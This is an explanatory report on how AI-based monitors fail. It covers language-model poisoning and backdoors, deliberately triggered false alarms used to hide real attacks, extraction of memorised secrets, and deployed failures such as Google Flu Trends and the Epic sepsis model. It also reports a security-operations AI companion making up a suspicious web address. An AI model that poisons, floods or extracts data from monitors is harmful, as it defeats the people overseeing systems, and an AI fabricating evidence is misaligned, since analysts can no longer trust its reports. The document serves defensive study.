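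But when Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the backdoor fired on only 1.4 percent of prompts, even though they counted a prompt if just one of 32 attempts succeeded. That figure is imprecise because it comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents are not always enough to poison a language model.

Poisoning public training data can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. A poisoned web page would reach a company's monitor only if the company built the monitor on a model that had trained on that page.

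Mateos Salles, Souly, Hu and their colleagues all poisoned models for research, and none of those models was a monitor. They showed that a small amount of planted data can control a language model under some conditions, but not how often criminals try this or how well it would work on a company's own detector.

### Raising false alarms on purpose

Attackers could also put a cue that the model links with attacks into harmless traffic, so that the detector raises false alarms until analysts stop taking its alarms seriously. They would have to know the cue and be able to send records that contain it, but they wouldn't need access to the company's systems.

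There is good evidence that a cue can set off an alarm. In *LoRA Users Beware*, the planted date could make the model predict either class. *InjecGuard* found that some prompt filters flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore".

A fairly small number of such alarms could hide real attacks. The detector in the background example raised about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them real. Suppose the analysts have time to check 200 alerts a day and choose them at random. They will see an average of 1.8 real alerts a day. If an attacker adds 9,000 harmless events that carry the cue, the average falls to 0.18, or about one real alert every five or six days. The extra events would increase the day's traffic by less than 1 percent.

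The rest of the argument is conjecture. The experiments on cues didn't include analysts, so they didn't test whether a flood of alerts would make people miss an attack. Analysts don't choose alerts at random, and thousands of alerts with the same cue are easy to group. A sudden flood might also warn the team that someone is testing its defences.

Grouping the alerts also carries a risk. If the team tells the detector to ignore anything with the cue, the attacker can add the cue to a real attack. Something similar happened at Cylance, although no attacker caused the false alarms. The company made exceptions for games because of the false alarms, and the researchers used those exceptions to bypass the detector. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, doubted that retraining would be simple, because removing the bias could bring the false alarms back.

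False alarms could also poison a detector that learns from analysts' decisions, as *REFINE* does. Each dismissed alert would become a training example that links the cue with harmless traffic. An attacker who kept triggering false alarms for long enough might teach the detector to ignore the cue without anyone deciding that it should. This is also a hypothesis, and the Cylance case supports only the part about exceptions.

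### Recovering memorised secrets

Operational data contain secrets because engineers keep logs to trace faults, and the details they need for this often also identify a person or a machine. A web server may record the full address of a request, including a login token. If someone types a password into the user-name box, it may appear in the record of the failed login. Scripts sometimes log the commands they run, including any passwords. Host names and staff names appear throughout, and together they can reveal how a network is organised.

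How much memorised data a model can leak depends on what it reads and what it produces. If a parser reduces each log line to an event type, the model never receives any password the line contained. A detector that outputs only a verdict can't print a password, although an unusually confident verdict on a guessed record may be a sign that the record was in the training data. A language model fine-tuned on raw logs carries the greatest risk because it can reproduce them as text. To extract a secret, an attacker must be able to query the model or obtain its weights, and often needs some of the text that came before the secret. A company that published an adapter trained on its own logs would make those weights available to attackers.

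Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A password that a script logs every night is therefore much more exposed than one that a user mistyped once. Removing exact duplicate lines would leave every copy of the password in place, because each log line has its own timestamp.

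A secret can be at risk even if it appears in very few documents. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, including some that occurred in only one training document. This fits Feldman's argument that accurate models may have to memorise rare examples. A password is such a case, because a model can't work it out from a common pattern.

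Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) compared models of different sizes from the same family. Training text was easier to extract when the model was larger, when the text was repeated more often in the training data, and when the prompt quoted more of it. A 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1 percent of its training data. The extra capacity that may help a detector store wrong labels harmlessly can therefore also make secrets in its training data easier to extract.

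Post-training doesn't reliably stop attackers from extracting training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. ChatGPT rarely repeated such passages in normal use, so ordinary testing would have made it seem safer than it was.

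Later measurements found that models memorise some texts far more completely than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books, including *1984*, almost entirely, but that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. An average memorisation rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has memorised a particular password.

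None of these studies measured a model fine-tuned on a company's logs. Such a model might leak more than these figures suggest, because fine-tuning often repeats a small set of records several times, and each repetition acts somewhat like another copy of the record in the training data. It might leak less if engineers removed credentials from the logs first. In the ChatGPT study, researchers rather than attackers extracted the data from a product in public use, and that product wasn't a monitor.

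Memorised logs are a greater danger when more people can query the model than can read the logs, because an intruder who can already read the logs has no need to extract them from the model. This happens, for example, when a supplier trains one assistant on several customers' logs and lets all of them use it.

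## Failures recorded in deployed monitoring systems

When a monitoring model fails in real use, the records usually show whether it raised an alarm and what harm followed. If the organisation keeps good data, the records can also include real error rates. They seldom show what went wrong inside the model, because vendors rarely publish their models' inputs and weights, and few organisations rerun a model with a suspected cue removed. The harm can therefore be documented without anyone establishing that the model had learned a spurious correlation.

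There is good evidence of a spurious correlation in Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches. The evidence is only suggestive for a sepsis model used in hundreds of US hospitals, and there is almost none for a gun detector that raised a false alarm at a Maryland school. Google's model and the first version of the sepsis model were far simpler than the large networks in this report, so they are better evidence of how monitors fail in use than of what large networks learn.

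### A flu monitor that partly detected winter

Google designed Flu Trends to use current searches to match official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically publishes those figures about two weeks late, so accurate estimates from searches would have given earlier warning.

Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points and kept the terms that fitted best. *The Parable of Google Flu* (*Science*, 2014) argues that this method was very likely to pick up terms unrelated to flu. The formula for chance correlations gives a maximum of only about 0.18 if the data points are independent. But flu figures for neighbouring weeks tend to rise and fall together. If the 1,152 points were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the maximum would be about 0.6.

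The season was also a hidden common cause of flu and some unrelated searches. Flu peaks in winter, when American high schools play basketball, so searches about high-school basketball closely matched the CDC's figures. The engineers removed such terms by hand, but this method could not catch terms that sounded medical and mainly followed the season, as searches for cold remedies might.

In 2009 the H1N1 flu pandemic arrived outside the usual season, and Flu Trends missed it completely. *The Parable of Google Flu* concludes that the first version had partly been detecting winter. This is unusually good evidence for a deployed system, because the engineers had already found seasonal search terms and the model failed when flu spread outside winter. But Google never published the 45 search terms it used, so outsiders couldn't remove the seasonal ones and measure the difference.

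Google updated the model in 2009, but the new version had a different problem, overestimating flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. Its estimates for the 2011–2012 season were more than 50 percent too high, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that the model's estimate was more than double the CDC's. A simple forecast from earlier CDC data had an average error 36 percent smaller than Google's. Combining the two made the error 52 percent smaller than Google's alone, so the search data did contain useful information.

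The cause of these overestimates is less certain. A common explanation was that alarming news stories had led healthy people to search for flu. *The Parable of Google Flu* says this may have contributed in the 2012–2013 season but can't explain more than two years of errors. It attributes more of the error to changes in Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and by February 2012 it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever. Someone with a cough might then have followed a suggestion and searched for flu treatments.

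The search-engine explanation for the model's errors is plausible but unproven. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the errors, but this is another correlation. It also comes from a public Google tool that provided only national data, whereas the engineers had built the model with regional data.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's record. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays.

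The Epic Sepsis Model had an AUC of 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. Billing codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began, which matters for a model meant to give early warning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

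One suspected cause is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, and an alert appears at 12:15. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at three o'clock, evaluators may later count the alert as a success, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when it appeared.

A doctor probably wouldn't order antibiotics without signs of infection, so the order isn't a cue in the strict sense. But its link with sepsis depends on the doctor's judgement, so it varies with prescribing habits and is absent for the patients who most need the alert, those whose sepsis nobody has noticed.

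Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list the antibiotic inputs among the possible reasons for the first version's poor results. They also tested both versions' accuracy before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test. Only the second version remained moderately accurate. The first version's result could mean that it relied on clinicians' actions, or that it detected sepsis late for some other reason. The study did not remove the antibiotic inputs and rescore the patients, so the inputs' role remains unconfirmed.

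Epic released the second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version replaced a fixed formula with a set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own records, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Its inputs still include medication and procedures, so clinicians' decisions can affect the score.

The 2026 study covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The researchers set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases they included. They excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using early scores for patients without a blood count. The last column of the table counts the excluded patients as missed.

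| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Precision | Sepsis cases left out | Recall with those cases included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

The second version did better than the first at all four. At the same 60 percent recall, the first version's precision was 7 to 14 percent, meaning it flagged roughly 7 to 14 patients for each real case. Staff using the second version would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

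### A false gun alarm in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police drew guns on a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland who had only a bag of crisps. Omnilert, a system that searches images from the school district's cameras for weapons, had flagged him as possibly armed.

The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., according to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). Safety staff reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, who didn't know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officers arrived at 7:23.

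Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the false alert and found that the system had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand rather than to the bag, The Baltimore Banner reported. A company spokesperson had earlier said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. These explanations conflict, and neither was reported with a test in which someone changed the hand or the bag and ran the image again. The cause of the alert inside the model is therefore unknown.

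The inspector also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race. The family of the student, who is Black, still believed race played a part. A model can treat groups differently without receiving race as an input, for example if it makes more errors on low-contrast images. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better test.

The system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. That suggests low precision but doesn't show how many weapons the system would miss. In this case, human review corrected the model's error almost at once, but the principal reported the alert without noticing the cancellation message. The inquiry found that a user viewing the alert on a phone could have overlooked the message after zooming in on the student's hand.

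### Language models in security operations centres

Field evidence about large models in security monitoring is recent and covers few cases. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes an AI companion that drafted verdicts on tickets in a working operations centre. The companion directly contradicted the analysts on seven tickets, each time calling the activity malicious when they had judged it benign.

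In one of these, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a machine's public internet address. A detection rule raised an alert because malware that steals information also uses such services. The alert linked to a page about one such malware program as documentation. The study calls the companion's verdict a clear case of confusion, and the companion may have taken the documentation as evidence about the computer. If every alert from that rule carries the same link, the link can't help distinguish infected machines from healthy ones. This resembles reliance on a cue, but it is a single ticket, and only rerunning it without the link could confirm the cause.

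On another ticket, the companion named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any search result. The analyst noticed that the companion had made it up. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* takes this as a sign that analysts remained vigilant, but one caught error doesn't show how many others they missed.

Surveys suggest that errors are common but provide little evidence about their causes. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports on a survey of 536 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which 63 percent had seen significant shortcomings in AI threat detection or response, including false alarms, trouble with new threats and confident wrong answers. The previous year's figure was 45 percent, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Wider use may explain some of the increase, because the share actively using AI in their security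 strategy rose from 50 to 78 percent over the same period.

Practitioners' worries are also changing. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucination, the models' tendency to invent facts. Many were still willing to adopt the models, citing competitive pressure.

### Misses that leave no trace

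Missed attacks are harder to notice than false alarms, which take up someone's time. A missed attack may leave no sign until the damage appears, and perhaps not even then. Suppose the detector from the background example, which flags nine of ten daily attacks, starts flagging only five. The number of alerts falls from about 1,009 to 1,005 a day, which is too small a change to notice. Google Flu Trends was easier to check because the CDC eventually published its figures, whereas a security team has no comparable count of the attacks it missed.

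Language models that investigate alerts can miss attacks when a search finds nothing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five approaches on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which were attacks. Depending on the approach, 97 to 208 of the attack investigations included at least one search that returned no results. Retrieving no records at all was associated with a high rate of dismissed attacks.

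In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian article about AI investigators in operations centres, Antipov (2026) warns against treating a missing record as proof of safety. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, that the agent searched for the wrong machine, or that the relevant logs never arrived.

All five approaches missed the same 26 of the 225 attacks. If each had missed 30 percent of attacks independently, on average fewer than one would have escaped all five. For independent errors to produce 26 shared misses, each approach would have had to miss about 65 percent. Unless they performed that badly, a second model checking the first would catch fewer errors than their separate miss rates suggest. A sixth system, which the researchers designed, escalated 23 of the 26, so not all of them were impossible to recognise. The experiment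 doesn't show whether the shared misses came from a common shortcut, missing records or attacks that were hard to detect.

### Analysts who were told an email was safe

Antipov's article also says that analysts given a "safe" verdict by an AI missed three times as many attacks as those who worked without its advice. This claim probably comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which found a ratio of 2.7. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening malware).

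The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. The control group of 52 saw the emails in random order without help. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and brief explanations, with the emails it labelled malicious first. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group but didn't know an AI had arranged them.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails collected for the trial, so Bono fabricated some. To create a wrong "not malicious" verdict, he took a malicious email, reversed the agent's verdict and attached an explanation that suited a similar harmless message. Each analyst's set contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly flagged. The analysts who saw the verdicts also read that about 80 percent of "malicious" verdicts and 95 percent of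 "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

| Type of email and analysts' response | With the agent's verdicts | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged: analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged: analyst also called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared: analyst missed it | 46% | 17% |

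For the control group, these categories describe the emails only, since its members never saw a verdict.

The last row matches the claim about missing three times as many attacks, which applies only to attacks that the agent had wrongly called safe. Across all five malicious emails in each set, both groups caught just over 80 percent. The ratio is also imprecise, with a rough 95 percent range of 1.4 to 5.2, because it is based on only about 26 misses in one group and 9 in the other.

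The agent's verdict may not explain the whole difference. The wrongly cleared email was never among the first five for analysts who saw the verdicts, but it could appear anywhere in the control group's random order. Some of the extra misses could have come from tiredness or from a belief that later emails were safer. Results from the group that saw the same order without the verdicts could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report that group's results for the wrongly cleared emails.

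Analysts who worked without the agent's verdicts also raised more false alarms. They called 35 percent of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared malicious, compared with 14 percent among analysts who saw the verdicts. The verdicts seem to have made analysts more willing to accept that an email was safe, which reduced false alarms when the agent was right but led them to miss malicious emails when it was wrong.

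Bono uses the result to defend the product's normal practice of closing emails the agent judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. He argues that analysts' review adds little because they usually agree with the agent. But analysts caught 54 percent of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared. If the agent catches 80 percent of attacks and analysts confirm 88 percent of those, the combined recall is about 70 percent. Having analysts review the cleared emails as well would raise it to about 81 percent, but they would have to read many more harmless messages.

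### Too many alerts

When events are rare, many false alarms are hard to avoid (see the base-rate calculation in the background section). One response is to suppress repeated alerts. In the 2026 sepsis study, suppressing further alerts about a patient for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low.

Another response is to leave alerts unread. Antipov cites a February 2026 survey by Vectra AI in which 1,450 specialists reported an average of almost 3,000 alerts a day per organisation, with 63 percent left unaddressed. These figures are practitioners' estimates, and Vectra AI sells threat detection. If they are roughly right, and analysts choose alerts at random, people would examine only about 33 percent of attacks even with a detector that flags 90 percent of them. Analysts try to choose better than at random, but they often use the same detector's scores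 to help them do so.

### Decay and retraining

A monitor can also get worse because the system around it changes. If the search-engine explanation for Google Flu Trends is right, Google made its own monitor less accurate by improving its search engine. A company could do the same to a log monitor such as DeepLog by updating the software that produces the logs. The team will see any false alarms the update causes, but if the update makes attacks look familiar to the monitor, the team won't notice the attacks it misses.

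Retraining on recent records, the obvious remedy, may use labels that depend on the old model's verdicts. Any attacks the old model missed would then be labelled as normal traffic. They probably share whatever led the model to clear them, so a large network could learn to treat that pattern as a sign of normal traffic.

Analysts who check the labels catch fewer mistakes if they have seen the model's verdict. At the rates in Bono's trial, if a model wrongly cleared 100 attacks, analysts working alone would label 17 of them harmless, while analysts who saw the verdict would label 46 harmless.

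The sepsis model shows how such a loop could arise in a hospital. The clinical definition in the 2026 study counts an infection as suspected only if staff take a body-fluid culture and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, so it can help create the label later used to count the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the second version's accuracy. They found that sepsis rates didn't change after the second version was introduced, but the four health systems had already been using alerts from the first, so the comparison can't show what the labels would have looked like without any alerts. The study also didn't measure whether retraining strengthened the effect.

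### One model at many customers

If 100 companies use different detectors, each with an independent 10 percent chance of missing a new attack, the attack will get past ten of them on average. If they all use the same detector and it behaves identically everywhere, the average is still ten, but there is a 10 percent chance that the attack gets past all 100. An attacker can also buy a copy and search for a weakness before choosing a victim, as the researchers who bypassed Cylance's antivirus product did.

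The first Epic model used the same fixed formula for every customer, but customers differ, and its AUC ranged from worse than chance to fairly good. This variation makes the model less likely to fail for every customer at once, but a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how it will perform at another.

Even a good average score at the new hospital can be misleading. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes tests by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers on medical images and other data. The model with the best average score could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of cases in a new setting. Some chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. These were experiments rather than deployment records, but a hospital that checked only the average would have missed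 the difference.

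## Trials of tests and remedies

A security team that suspects its detector uses a shortcut has to find the cue, which may be one of hundreds of fields. It then has to stop the detector from using the cue without causing it to miss attacks it used to catch. Researchers have tested methods for both tasks, though mostly on website traffic, photographs and sound recordings rather than on live monitoring systems.

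### Scoring every field against the label

*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for cues in the data before a model is trained. Its tool, BiasSeeker, extracts every field from every packet, converts the values to numbers, and discards fields that never change or only count packets. It then ranks the remaining fields by how much each reveals about the label and passes the top ones to a person.

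The score is called adjusted mutual information (AMI). It builds on entropy, written H, which measures in bits how unpredictable a variable is. A label that is "attack" half the time and "benign" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits of uncertainty about the label Y that disappear once the field X is known. The adjusted score is

AMI = (I(X; Y) − E) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E),

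where E is the mutual information to expect if the labels were shuffled at random.

Subtracting E matters for fields with many values. If every packet had its own serial number, that number would identify every label and remove the full bit of uncertainty. It would do the same after any shuffling, so E would also be 1 bit and the score would be zero. A yes-or-no field that always matched the label would score 1.

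The person then uses knowledge of network protocols to decide which high-scoring fields should not predict the label, and sorts those fields by the kind of problem they cause.

| Kind of field | Examples | Why it is suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers that leak the label | Addresses, ports, the server name in the handshake | Researchers often assign labels with their help |
| Numbers with an arbitrary starting point | TCP sequence numbers and timestamps | All packets in a session share the leading digits |
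| Fields set by the surroundings | Window size, checksum, time to live | They reflect the network or the machine more than the activity |

Finally, the team masks the suspect fields with zeros or random values and measures how accuracy changes. It can also replace numbers that have an arbitrary starting point with the difference between one packet and the next, which preserves real information such as the pause between packets.

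Wang and colleagues scored the fields of 19 public datasets covering VPN traffic, malware and encrypted applications. Addresses and ports ranked near the top for all three tasks. Replacing raw timestamps with relative ones lowered the scores most in the malware datasets, which means that much of the information in those timestamps came from their starting values. The window size, which limits how much data the other machine may send, depended heavily on connection quality. The researchers compared field distributions on a fast, stable network and a slow, unreliable one using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.36 for window size and 0.06 for packet length.

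### What masking the suspects showed

The team tested masking on only six of the 19 datasets, using the pre-trained model NetMamba and a decision tree. The table shows accuracy in percent, both with all fields kept and with addresses and ports set to zero.

| Dataset | NetMamba, all fields | NetMamba, masked | Decision tree, all fields | Decision tree, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (applications) | 94.7 | 92.1 | 89.4 | 87.9 |
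| CSTNET (websites) | 98.9 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| ISCXVPN | 88.5 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 85.9 |
| SurfsharkVPN | 96.2 | 94.1 | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| USTC-TFC (malware) | 98.0 | 96.6 | 98.1 | 96.5 |
| Ransomware | 39.1 | 28.7 | 38.1 | 27.2 |

Most of these losses are small for fields that ranked so high. The researchers split each dataset's flows at random, so the masked models could still use other traces of the same machines and sessions. NetMamba lost far more on USTC-TFC when Yu and colleagues tested it on new machines, which suggests that masking the obvious identifiers under a random split leaves much of the problem unsolved.

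NetMamba's accuracy rose slightly on three of the six datasets when the server name was set to zero, although Wang and colleagues write that removing the name always lowered accuracy. They also say BiasSeeker improves performance under distribution shift, but a random split of one dataset can't show that.

A high AMI score is a reason to suspect that a field's correlation with the label is spurious, but it is not proof. The timing of a slow denial-of-service attack would score highly even though timing is a core feature of that attack. The score also does not show whether a given model uses the field. When the researchers zeroed the sequence and acknowledgement numbers in SurfsharkVPN, NetMamba lost 10.5 points and the decision tree lost 1.4, although both had the same data to learn from.

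### Cues that a field score can miss

BiasSeeker may not rank the fields a model exploits near the top. Its developers argue that it should, because a model can only exploit a field that shares some information with the label, but sharing some information only puts the score above zero. A field that is useless alone can also be decisive in combination with others.

Suppose the testers used machine A for attacks on Fridays and machine B for attacks on Mondays, then recorded harmless traffic from A on Mondays and from B on Fridays, with the same number of flows in each of the four groups. Half of each machine's flows are attacks, and so are half of each day's flows. Machine and day therefore each score zero, but together they identify every attack, and a network or a decision tree could easily learn the combination.

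Cues that are weak individually but predict the label well together cause a similar difficulty. Each of the 100 features in the earlier example would score only about 0.007. BiasSeeker also scores packets one at a time, so it can't detect a cue in their order.

The formula can rank a strong cue too low when there are only two labels. If a dataset has 1,024 equally common addresses, and half are used only for attacks and the rest never are, the address determines the label. But the address has an entropy of 10 bits and the label has 1, so the address scores about 0.1. A yes-or-no field that predicts the label correctly 90 percent of the time scores 0.53. The problem is smaller in datasets with dozens of labels, which may be why addresses ranked highly in the 19 datasets the team examined.

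Scoring each field by how well a simple rule based on it predicts the label avoids that distortion. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) fits a decision stump, a rule with a single threshold, to each field of an intrusion dataset and tests it on held-out data. The study began with time to live, a counter that falls by one at each step across the network. Each machine sets the counter to a default starting value, often 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows. The value received therefore reflects the sender's operating system and distance, not what the sender is doing.

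The researchers then removed suspect fields in stages, leaving 36, then 32, then 29. The models' performance on other datasets did not improve steadily, as it should have if every removed field had been only a spurious cue. The fields they removed at the second stage included packet lengths, which can reflect the laboratory's tools but can also carry real information about an attack.

### Asking the model what it used

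Explanation methods start from the trained model instead of the data. LIME alters a record many times and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. SHAP calculates each feature's average effect on the output when it is added to different combinations of the other features. Both may give the model records that can't exist, such as a non-TCP flow with TCP settings, or a flow whose average packet length exceeds its maximum. The model's outputs for such records are weak evidence of how it handles real traffic.

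*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual methods with versions designed to respect rules of this kind. In six of 12 combinations of model and dataset, ordinary LIME returned the same top features on every run. With the rule-respecting version, two runs shared on average 57.5 percent of the features returned by either. The new version also sampled records differently, so the rules may not account for the whole change. Even so, ordinary LIME's perfect repeatability did not guarantee that its explanations were sound.

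Different explanation methods also disagreed about the same traffic. Across 12 pairings of model and explanation method, the rank correlation between their lists of features averaged between 0.26 and 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because different models may use different features. But LIME and SHAP also disagreed about a single network trained on one dataset, with a correlation of −0.14. An analyst who read only one of these lists could easily suspect the wrong field.

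That study planted no cues, so it can't show which list was closer to the truth. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) chose training clips in which one sound always accompanied another, such as laughter with applause, so they knew what their models might have learned. The classifiers used a large pre-trained audio model with frozen weights. To explain a classification, the team masked 100-millisecond pieces of a clip, kept the pieces that affected the output most, and had six audio-language models describe them. Another language model then looked for recurring descriptions.

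The procedure identified three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned. For the fourth, in which wind accompanied birdsong, it reported only a "continuous sound", which a person would have to identify by listening. It also reported beeps in applause clips, which seem to have come from music cut off abruptly. The concepts it lists are therefore leads that a person has to follow up.

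### Changing one thing at a time

To decide whether a shortcut existed, Bolaños and colleagues tested each model on clips with and without the accompanying sound, instead of relying on explanations. They kept the clips of all other classes the same. They also trained a second model on clips that lacked the accompanying sound, which makes it possible to check whether one set of clips was simply easier. The figures below are percentage-point differences in average recall, calculated from the study's results.

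| Target and accompanying sound | Gain from the sound, model trained with it | Gain from the sound, model trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, female speech | 26.8 | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| Applause, laughter | 7.5 | −9.8 | 17.3 |
| Car, male speech | 13.0 | 0.6 | 12.4 |
| Bird, wind | 17.6 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Dog, clock | −0.6 | −3.5 | 2.9 |

The study used only the first column of figures to decide which shortcuts were real. Clips of birds with wind were also easier for the other model, which had no chance to learn the shortcut, so about half of the gain on those clips may not be due to the shortcut. Applause with laughter was harder for that model, so the first column understates how much the laughter helped. Each test contained only about 50 clips of the target sound, and the individual scores have margins of error of four to eight points, so small differences mean little.

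This kind of test varies the cue and holds the event fixed. Risse and Böhme did the opposite with their flawed and patched functions, varying the flaw and holding nearly everything else fixed. A detector can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if it ignores the laboratory machine's address but flags any large transfer, changing the address will have no effect, but the detector will wrongly flag a harmless transfer of the same size. Pairs that differ only in the core feature are a more demanding test because the tester doesn't have to guess the cue in advance. They are also harder to make, because someone must make an attack harmless without changing the rest of the record.

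Removing features takes less work, but the results are easier to misread. El-Mahmoud and colleagues deleted about 85 percent of the inputs, keeping those that one explanation method ranked highest, and retraining on the rest lowered scores by a median of only 0.7 points. When inputs overlap this much, deleting a single cue and retraining will often leave the score unchanged, even if the original model depended on that cue. Fields that no live detector would receive should be removed before any test begins. Roy and Minu excluded 17 such bookkeeping columns, including row numbers and the recorded start time of each attack.

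### One detector under successive tests

The following figures are invented. A company's detector catches 97 percent of attacks in an ordinary shuffled test. The team makes the test harder in stages, always setting the alarm threshold so that 0.1 percent of harmless flows trigger it. The team also runs a simple packet-count rule on the same data for comparison.

| Test | Detector's recall | Packet-count rule's recall |
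|---|---|---|
| Shuffled flows | 97% | 62% |
| No session in both training and test data | 89% | 61% |
| Test sessions also later than all training sessions | 80% | 58% |
| Suspect fields also swapped between test flows | 61% | 58% |
| Harmless flows replaced by near-copies of the attacks | 35% | 4% |

The rule's score barely changes when the sessions are separated, so the new test sessions don't seem much harder in general. The detector's score therefore probably fell eight points because it could no longer use details it had memorised from sessions that appeared in both the training and test sets.

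The detector scores nine points lower when tested on later sessions, and the rule scores three points lower. Some attackers may have changed their methods, which would make the task harder for any detector. The rest of the drop could come from timestamps, software versions or other features that were correct when the company recorded them but are now out of date.

The 19-point fall after swapping addresses and other suspect fields means that either the detector was using them or the swaps produced unfamiliar combinations. The team can check which by retraining on swapped data. If recall returned to 78 percent, the remaining fields would hold most of the information the detector needed, though they might include another cue. If recall reached only 61 percent, the neural network would be three points better than counting packets, and the company might reasonably question whether it is worth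 the price.

The last test compares attacks with harmless near-copies from the same machine and tool, at the same volume. The packet-count rule fails because it can't tell the two apart. The detector still catches 35 percent of the attacks, so it has learned something beyond volume, though far less than the earlier figure of 97 percent suggested.

The drops in performance can't be added up to give the share that was "spurious". A model might lose the same points when tested on a new session or with a swapped address, and the loss is counted under whichever test removes them first.

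### Training with known groups

A team that knows the cue can divide the training data into groups by label and cue. For example, harmless flows from the laboratory machine form one group and harmless flows from elsewhere form another. The simplest remedy weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that rare groups count as much as common ones. This can fail once a model can memorise the rare examples, as the theory of overparameterised models predicts.

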